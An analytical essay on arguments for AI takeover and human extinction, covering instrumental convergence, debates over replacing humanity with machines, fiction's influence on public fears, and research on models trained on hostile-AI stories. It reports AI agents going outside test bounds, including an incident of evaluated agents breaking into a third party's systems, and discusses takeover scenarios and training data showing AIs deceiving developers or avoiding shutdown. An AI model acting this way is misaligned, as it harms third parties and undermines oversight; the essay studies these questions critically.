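Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that human beings reflect on their goals and change them. They think a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was a waste of a life. But that person could judge counting by many other things, such as boredom, loneliness and the company of people who did something else. A machine whose only final goal was calculating digits of pi could judge that goal only by whether it helped calculate pi, so it would have no reason to change it. If the machine had many goals, as a trained system probably would, it might well revise some of them in light of others. Whether this left people better off would depend on what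 the other goals were.

Realists also can't be sure what the machine would discover. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

A more modest objection is stronger. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for treating a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about people as likely, when Bostrom had argued only that it was possible. To judge how likely it is, we have to look at how engineers build AI systems and how those systems behave.

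### What most machines would do

Critics of the instrumental convergence thesis also distinguish between what would be useful to a machine and what it would do. The philosopher David Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He thinks the usual arguments for disaster need the last claim but mostly support the first.

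Thorstad wouldn't rob the bank, because he cares about other people. A machine that cared about nobody would need some other reason not to rob it, such as the risk of getting caught. His example is therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI systems in general will seize power, but a weak one to the idea that indifferent ones will.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical result that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, and each state has a score. If shutdown scores 3, the best states on the left score 2 and the best on the right score 1, the agent shuts down. But if we shuffle the scores, the 3 will more often land in one of the rooms, because they contain more states, and the agent will go there instead.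 Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. For most ways of shuffling the scores, it is better to keep more options open, and shutdown leaves only one.

Thorstad replies by adding Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave. It contains an enormous number of connected states, and in each one the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same mathematics, most shuffled scores now favor Dreamland. If the theorem predicts what real machines will do, we can make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If a clever machine would reject the offer, then counting states was never a good guide to its behavior. Either way, the machine we build will act on the scores it has, and we can learn little about its behavior from shuffled versions of them.

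Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Dmitri Gallow asked what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do, and found a tendency to keep options open. But as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that removing people might reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. A machine that stored everyone's brain scan, as Consensus-1 does, would lose fewer of those options. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that claims about instrumental convergence rely on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support the frightening conclusions.

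Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He finds at least an element of truth in it, but says that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they bring until we know what it wants. For example, whether a large army brings more power than a large library depends on the agent's plan. He adds that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The machines in these stories are agents of that kind, so the objections weaken the thesis least for them.

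### Disregard in present systems

Evidence about real AI systems bears on whether training tends to produce indifference, though it can't show what a superintelligence would do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, and it refused because the plan would cause needless harm. This counts against the old picture of AI as a genie that takes instructions literally. It is weaker evidence about the model's priorities, since a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when carrying out a task.

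Some AI systems have gone outside the bounds of their tests. Yudkowsky describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model kept looking and found a way to complete the task outside the intended exercise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

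Nothing in that finding suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted something its security protected, which is also how HQU starts out in Gwern's story. The incident is good evidence that a trained system can harm a third party in pursuit of a task without any hostility, and it makes indifference more plausible than it was when Bostrom wrote about counting sand. It is poor evidence that such a system would seek unlimited matter, since the agents were after information about a scorer.

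## The view that machines should replace humanity

Most people who argue about whether a superintelligence would remove humanity agree that this would be a disaster. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to analyze the arguments in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that guests who disagree about existential risk differ mainly over forecasts and causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the danger overstated and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers superintelligence uncontrollable, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. A small number of scientists and technologists instead defend succession, the replacement of humanity by machines, as acceptable or even good.

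### Mind children, artilects and worthy successors

The view's language of parents and children comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He writes that our genes, after billions of years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing brains that can build minds without genes. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes this line with disapproval. Moravec expects people to live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents, while the machines go out into the universe. He thinks little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how particular minds worked. He also believes that a person is a pattern and not a body, so people who wanted to stay with the machines could become uploads.

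In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, expects humanity to split over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines so far beyond us that he compares them to gods. The Cosmists want to build them and regard it almost as a religious duty. The Terrans fear that artilects would exterminate us and will kill the Cosmists to prevent it. De Garis thinks billions could die in this war, in which people would do most of the killing. He presents both sides' arguments and admits that he is torn, but he sides with the Cosmists.

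Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said at a Toronto conference in 2023 that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, with an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, and that humans are not the final beings in existence. In another talk that year, "AI Succession", he said we should not resist our successors. He also quoted Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), which says they may "displace us from existence", a warning that Truthdig attributes to Sutton himself. Sutton's own tone is more cheerful, and the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (2026) recommends that we embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

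Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to be replaced only by a "worthy successor", an AI so far above us in ability and moral value that we would want it to take our place. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium he held on the subject in New York in September 2025, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is carrying it like a torch. If a machine could carry it further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he was fine with nobody surviving, because AI systems learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

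These writers tend to conflate three claims: that succession is inevitable, that biology has no special moral worth, and that our successors would have better lives than we do. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

### Is succession inevitable?

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that AI succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

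Even if every step of Sutton's argument is true, it shows only that people will lose control. Stross's settlers on Saturn have lost control but are still alive. To show that Earth would be left without people, the argument would need further premises about the machines' goals, which Sutton doesn't supply. He also allows that the successors might be augmented humans.

The steps aren't certain either. Countries with no common government phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals had substitutes and countries weren't hoping to win wars with them. In an undated set of slides, Sutton himself put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent and the chance that it would never arrive at 10 percent, so by his own estimate its arrival isn't inevitable.

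Inevitability also doesn't make something good. We will all die, but we don't usually conclude that doctors should stop trying to delay death. If succession couldn't be stopped, there would be no need to ask people not to resist it. Sutton's better point is that some successions would be worse than others and we should think about which one we get. Patel agreed and pressed him on it, saying that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

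Others expect something similar without celebrating it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a 2026 Harvard lecture, that many people in the technology industry quietly assume human primacy will end. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and run the factories better than people can, giving its owners a strong incentive to hand over control. If every company did this, the market might come to serve machines more than people. Stross described much the same process in *Accelerando*, and neither he nor Ball recommends it.

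By the autumn of 2026, people were using "handoverism" to mean the plan to deliberately let AI systems take charge. The alignment researcher Jan Leike denied that there was a consensus for it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi wrote that most companies don't want a handover but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knew of was at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. A handover wouldn't necessarily mean replacing humanity, since machines in charge of everything might run it for our benefit. But it would leave people unable to object if the machines later decided to replace them.

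### The charge of speciesism

In the best-known exchange about succession, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at a party in the Napa Valley for wanting to protect humanity from digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, tells the story in *Life 3.0* (2017). Vox dates it to 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk has the two men arguing at a birthday party in 2013. These accounts all come from Musk and other guests, so they are weak evidence of what Page thinks and don't show how he would defend his view.

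The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism" in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where it means giving a creature's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species. Singer argues that a pig's suffering counts because the pig can suffer and so has interests. His argument doesn't apply to a machine that feels nothing, since it has no interests for Musk to neglect.

If the machines do feel, though, the claim about biology needs only one more premise, that a mind's moral importance depends on its capacity to feel, think and care, whatever it is made of. Many people who dread being replaced accept this, including Yudkowsky. So does Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible, who has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The premise implies that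 a conscious machine would matter morally too, but not that it should replace us, just as Singer's argument about pigs doesn't imply that we should get rid of farmers.

The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought that a person who resisted them would be doing nothing shameful. We would be entitled to ask one another which side we were on. Vox's reporter argues similarly that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This reasoning is persuasive about self-defence but less so as a general licence to side with one's own kind, because people have also taken sides by race and nation, and the aliens could say the same about themselves.

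In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson presents AI systems as humanity's descendants rather than its rivals. He says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He defines a descendant as anything, with or without DNA, that we cause to resemble us and that tends to produce more things like itself. A novel that inspires other novels is therefore a descendant of its author, and a computer virus is too, though a weak one. Advanced AI systems would be particularly good descendants, he argues, because they are inheriting nearly all of our culture.

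One difficulty is that a machine can be both a descendant and a rival, and if it arrives within our lifetimes it will exist alongside us. One of Hanson's criteria for descendants worth indulging is that they do the least harm to our other descendants. A machine that removed humanity would kill or displace our grandchildren, so it would do very badly by that criterion. Sutton had suggested that we could choose to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and we would not want to hand power to a future generation of them.

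### Whether anybody would be better off

We can't say that the successors would have better lives without knowing whether they would be conscious. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) expresses confidence that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whatever it runs on. If that is right, Faggella's torch can hardly go out. But the paper offers this as a personal remark, and nobody has shown that it is true. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" and judges that current AI systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious.

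If the machines were not conscious, succession could produce what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence*, a technologically advanced civilization with nobody in it to enjoy anything. The machines might still talk movingly about their happiness because they had learned from us how to do it. Replacement would also be very hard to reverse once we had found out.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would accept AI successors more readily if, besides being conscious, they were clearly separate individuals and had something like art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal would lead an AI to develop some of these traits. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips, but it would have no such reason to write music for pleasure.

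*Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a world shared with AI, describes a "temptation of replacement" that utilitarians in particular face. Suppose a billion people have wonderful lives worth 90 points each. If the same resources could run a hundred billion digital minds with lives worth one point each, the total would rise from 90 billion to 100 billion, and anyone who judges only by the total should replace the people with the digital minds. Derek Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant in *Reasons and Persons*.

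*Eigenism* argues against this view using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit for what a group achieves. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. The only doctor in a village gets full credit for its medicine, whereas a thousand identical doctors would get a thousandth each, because only the first to join adds anything. Under this rule, billions of interchangeable AI copies no longer outweigh the people they would replace. But the rule seems to work against people too. A lonely man whose job anyone could do adds little to the group, though he presumably matters as much as the doctor.

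Better minds could exist without taking our place. A civilization of blissful machines could leave us the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it and lose very little. A reader replying to *Alignment and Succession*, a LessWrong post critical of replacing humanity, describes a designed forest with no mosquitoes and with bears that never attack anyone. The reader would love it to exist somewhere, even in place of some poorer forests, but wouldn't replace every forest on Earth with it. A successor that strictly maximized total value would still take our sunlight, but Faggella might not consider it worthy.

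### Value is Fragile

Yudkowsky's 2009 post "Value is Fragile" is mainly about what humanity's machine successors would care about. He thinks that unless they inherited our values in detail, the future they created would probably be worthless, even by broad-minded standards. Many people imagine instead that if human values disappeared, something strange but splendid would replace them.

He argues that humans have many values and that losing just one can ruin the rest. He imagines a mind with nearly everything we value except our dislike of boredom. It finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the stars go out. Another mind keeps the feelings we enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything. It feels over and over that it has made a great discovery or found the perfect lover, without discovering anything or meeting anyone. Both minds could be conscious and very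 happy, so they would still carry Faggella's torch.

Sutton asked Patel whether there are any universal values we can all agree on, and pointed out that children always come up with values their grandparents find odd. Patel replied that parents can teach honesty without an agreed theory of morality. Sutton is right about the children, but they still get bored, fall in love, and want their friends to be real. More broadly, Sutton hopes the universe is passing from an age of replicators, like us, who can make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, to an age of design. Design would help if engineers could write boredom into a machine, but they train today's systems much more than they design them.

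Hanson's post suggests a stronger reply, since a machine that inherits our culture might also inherit most of our values. Language models encode a great deal about boredom and love, though believers in orthogonality would answer that encoding a value doesn't mean acting on it. Yudkowsky's examples also don't fully support his claim that nearly everything would be lost. They show that some omissions would be fatal, but we don't know how likely a trained system is to have one.

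### People who haven't agreed

None of this gives any weight to the people who would be replaced. A couple who could have had a happier child would still wrong the one they have by getting rid of him. Removing eight billion people to make room for better minds would likewise wrong each of them, however good the minds were. Sutton seems to accept this. Near the end of the interview he said we should want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called it a very important point.

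It rules out most versions of what he predicts. If 999 people in a thousand agreed to be replaced, eight million would still refuse. A voluntary succession would have to leave them somewhere to live and enough power to keep it. A superintelligence could also manipulate many people into agreeing, as CelestAI does, and their consent would then mean little.

A defender might answer that nobody need die early. People could have fewer children until the last of them died of old age, cared for by machines, which is roughly what Moravec had in mind. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do now, from cancer research to building institutions, would lose its point for us if we knew that no people would come after us. A successionist would say that machines could continue the work, which might satisfy some researchers. *Why I Am Not a Successionist*,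 another LessWrong post, instead favors a future in which our actual descendants spread more slowly and with less total value over one that belongs to a "better" AI, although it would support building a worthy successor if extinction were nearly certain anyway.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes for Truthdig, thinks the camp includes many more people than those who openly support succession. According to Torres, many people who warn about AI extinction would be content for posthumans to replace our species, and disagree with the accelerationists only about which posthumans. *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, published by Truthdig in 2026, applies this argument to the head of OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2017 that we could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could merge with it. The article calls the merger extinction too, since everyone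 would end up as software.

That overstates what Altman wrote. He said that merging could take many forms, including close friendship with a chatbot, and he called the upload the "full-on-crazy version". Whether uploading is extinction also depends on whether the upload is the same person. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* raises the better question of who would be allowed to merge. A biologist at Faggella's symposium, who was enthusiastic about merging, had already said that only a select group would make the transition. Altman posted on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

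### Judging the stories' endings

A successionist has as much reason as anyone to hate the ending of *Universal Paperclips*, which leaves a universe full of paperclips with nobody in it. Clippy isn't a much better successor, because even if it were conscious, it would want only to increase the number in a counter. Whether a successionist should welcome the Vile Offspring of *Accelerando* depends on whether they feel and care about anything, which Stross leaves open.

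By the end of *R.U.R.*, the robots who inherit the Earth can love each other. This makes the last scene hopeful but doesn't excuse the massacre, because whether the survivors have anything worth having is a separate question from how they got it. Yudkowsky fears that the successors will be happy but have nothing to be happy about, and the office creatures in *AI 2027* come closest to this. They are certainly cheerful and may well be conscious, but they do nothing except express approval.

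## How readers and researchers have used these stories

Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) argues against treating stories as evidence. He wrote it eighteen years before he and Soares published the story of Sable. In it, he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first thing he hears about is *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. According to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he had already named the mistake in a 2003 talk.

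He thinks these people treat the films as history from another planet, though he doesn't accuse them of believing them. Nobody who had watched the *Terminator* series hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when he asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war, as if they were recalling a real event.

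Stories make poor forecasts partly because an author has to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which a man boards an alien ship holding a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. Authors also need a plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that we never see films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although that may be much more probable than a robot invasion that human heroes defeat.

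Yudkowsky also argues that most of the work in forecasting is finding the possibilities worth considering. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If machines keeping people in capsules is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, singling it out takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the possibilities to four. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is acting as if they already had those 98 bits.

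Yudkowsky once caught himself making excuses for a fictional character as if he were real. Somebody had cited a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that Vinge didn't expect much from brain implants, and Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware.

By this standard, Sable isn't evidence either. The essay does let readers give some weight to an author's choices if they reflect the author's best forecast, which is more plausible for scenario fiction than for *The Matrix*. But that weight comes from what the author knows, and telling it as a story adds none. Readers have made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's own later fiction. One objected that a dialogue between two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, slips evidence in through the plot, and another replied that Klurl's examples are real. This only partly answers the objection, because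 an author who already knows which examples are real can easily write a character who keeps picking them.

### Film villains and indifferent machines

Writers on AI risk also object that the famous films show the wrong kind of machine. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work had a Terminator in it. She says people imagine a scheming machine, although real AI systems are not malevolent.

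In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) explains to policymakers the difference between an AI that is hostile to humans and one that is indifferent to them. He had co-edited a book of essays for and against the idea of a technological singularity, and found that nearly all the serious accounts rejected the idea of a robot uprising and described the danger as indifference. As examples of harm done through indifference, he writes that we keep pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon, and that hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. He complains that critics attack film plots and then attribute those plots to researchers who had disowned them.

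Eden's examples don't quite fit his division. He counts the machines of *The Matrix* as malevolent, although they farm people much as he says we farm pigs, out of indifference. He also still uses stories himself, recommending *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* as a better guide than *The Terminator* and using Bostrom's paperclip factory as the standard example of the danger. He chose these stories to illustrate an argument he already accepts on other grounds, which seems a fair use of fiction. His confidence that human traits such as malice won't appear in AI by themselves is harder to share now that companies train AI systems on human writing, including stories about villains.

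### Hopes and fears in Britain

Scholars usually sort AI stories more by what people want and fear than by the machine's motive. Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope for a life free of work and fear that nobody will need them. Whether the hope turns into the fear depends on who is in control.

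In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people about all eight ideas in an online survey weighted to represent the British population. Respondents scored each idea from 1 to 10. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and scores of 8 to 10 as excited. On a separate question about likelihood, scores of 8 to 10 count as thinking the idea likely.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
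|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
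| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Cave and colleagues call the idea in the fourth row "uprising", but the statement they showed people doesn't mention machines harming anyone. The 30 percent who thought it likely may have been thinking of an AI like Skynet or CelestAI, or only of a program that is very good at a narrow task such as chess.

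The survey is also weak evidence about the influence of fiction. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. Of those 14, six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. British tabloids often illustrate AI news with the Terminator, so Cave and colleagues were surprised that people with less education and income were less likely to have heard of the idea of an uprising (39 percent compared with 47 percent).

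These answers date from before ChatGPT. In a later UK government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a third of the public reported using chatbots at least once a month. A growing share expected AI to be bad for society overall, and "scary" was still a common word for it. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a newer poll, in which much of the worry was about jobs, especially for young people starting work. People have become gloomier about AI as they have come to know it better, so unfamiliarity and old films can't fully explain their fear.

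### Films that people know but don't believe

When researchers ask people whether films have influenced them, many say yes. In *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), a survey of 151 students in Jammu, India, 67.5 percent called science fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Other surveys have found that people's attitudes to AI correlate with how much science fiction they watch, but this may be because people who already worry about machines choose different films.

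For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. None of them studied technical subjects. The students described a very bad future with AI, a very good one, and the one they actually expected. Fifty of them brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

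The bad futures had burning cities, robot dictators and people living in hiding. The good ones were short and vague, and many described little more than a better robot vacuum cleaner. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap and argue that people who can't picture a good future will find it harder to work towards one.

The films had less effect on what the students expected. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, while six considered it completely unrealistic. Most thought it greatly exaggerated real problems, and they placed the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so unfair to it. Students in the later interviews relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots.

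The students didn't believe the films but thought of them first, which is close to what Yudkowsky described in 2007. The interviews can't show that the films caused the gap, because there was no comparison group of people who had never come across them. A question about a very negative future also prompts people to think of films. And disasters may be easier to describe because they come with a plot, as one student pointed out.

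To find out whether fiction changes beliefs, researchers would have to have some people read a takeover story and others read something else, then compare the two groups, preferably months later. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research up to 2025, concludes that the effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

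Even if these stories have a large effect on the public, it might not be harmful. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) accepts that apocalyptic stories may weaken confidence in useful technology, but argues that they also let the public examine a fear and judge whether it is justified. Vicsek and Pinter's findings suggest that this doesn't always work, because people may dismiss a real danger when it sounds like a film.

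Some organizations have tried to supply the missing stories about good futures. The Future of Life Institute has run contests for short fiction set in a plausible, good world in 2045. Such stories may help people decide what they want, but by Yudkowsky's standard they are no better evidence about the future than frightening ones.

### Fiction as metaphor

These uses all assume that the stories are really about AI. Hermann warned against relying on such stories in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020). In a later article, *Artificial intelligence in fiction: between narratives and metaphors*, she argued that fictional machines are mostly a dramatic device for thinking about people and politics. Writers make robots humanlike because drama needs characters, and readers who treat those robots as forecasts will misunderstand both the story and the technology.

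A metaphorical reading suits *R.U.R.* very well, as Čapek's own remarks about the play confirm, but it suits Gwern's story badly because few authors support a metaphor with links to research. A story can also work both metaphorically and literally. Čapek's robots stand for exploited workers, but their pointless coal mining also illustrates well how a machine could keep working when nobody benefits.

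Professionals also sometimes read fiction too literally. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a hundred-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which she describes as a storytelling device. In the same piece, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that stories written mostly by and for young white men directly influence AI researchers and their work. Her claim is plausible, but it is a commentator's judgement, and nobody has measured the effect.

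### The comparison with religion

Other critics see stories of AI extinction as religious stories in a new form. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared the writings of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people escape a flawed world for a perfect one, where they have better bodies. Singler has found similar themes in how people talk about AI. "The rapture of the nerds", a mocking name for the singularity, is also the title of a novel by Stross and Cory Doctorow. *Big bang, low bar* reports that in 2023 *The Washington Post* quoted critics who said that claims about existential risk sounded closer to religion than research.

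The comparison with the religious apocalypse fits some of these stories much better than others. The happy, endless life in *Friendship Is Optimal* strongly resembles heaven. But the religious apocalypse has a judge who cares how people have lived and saves some of them, and Clippy does neither.

A resemblance to religion may help explain why an idea attracts people, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. A full nuclear war would look much like the Book of Revelation, and the weapons that could cause one exist. A better test is whether believers let evidence change their minds. *AI 2027* published numbers that anyone could check, which matters more than the revision of its dates, since disappointed prophets have also revised theirs.

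### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

The most common political complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee considered the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

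One of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the books by Bostrom and Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. This is an opinion, but some figures suggest how much attention the subject gets. Koçak and colleagues analyzed Lex Fridman interviews and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, nearly as many as about jobs (120) and human relationships (98) combined. However, this is one podcast, and we can't tell what its guests would have discussed instead.

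*Big bang, low bar* replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show that the discussion has no downsides.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which tested whether reading about existential threats from AI makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate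 harms such as bias and misinformation, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

The second experiment did show a slight sign of distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed significance, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

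*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the finding as proof that the complaint is false, and objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used when she announced it. The experiments are strong evidence that a few headlines don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about ministers, editors and research funders, who have limited time and money and are the people critics mostly have in mind. The experiments also tested headlines, and a novel or film might stay with people longer.

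*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about human extinction from AI have failed to produce sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work in campaigning and communications, and agreeing with a message in a test is much easier than joining a campaign. But if they are right, stories in which everyone dies are a poor way to get people to prevent extinction.

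## AI models trained on stories of hostile AI

Stories about hostile machines may also affect real ones. Language models learn from text that includes film plots, jokes about Skynet, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. If someone tells a model that it is an AI and asks what it will do, it may act like the AIs in that text. Alexander Turner, the DeepMind researcher whose theorem about shuffled scores Thorstad criticized, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. He discusses it in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, an essay he posted to LessWrong as TurnTrout (2025).

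The idea assumes that language models can act on descriptions in their training text. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on text saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When told that it was Pangolin, a model sometimes replied in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

In Gwern's story, HQU reads about Clippy and comes to suspect that it is Clippy. Self-fulfilling misalignment doesn't require such a suspicion, only that a model predict that an AI in a certain position would lie, and then produce the lie. Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

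### Models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing language models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. They trained another on text from which they had removed any document that mentioned Skynet, HAL 9000, an AI company or a technical term such as "RLHF", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The filter removed 9.3 percent of the main body of text, much of it unrelated to fiction. "Machine learning" was among the most common triggers. One flagged document was a podcast transcript in which a guest predicts genocidal conflict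 with any species as clever as ours.

Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of new documents, roughly 1 percent of the total. Other language models wrote these documents in the style of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. In one model's documents, an AI in a difficult situation takes a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. In the other model's documents, the AI behaves well, often after considering the misaligned action.

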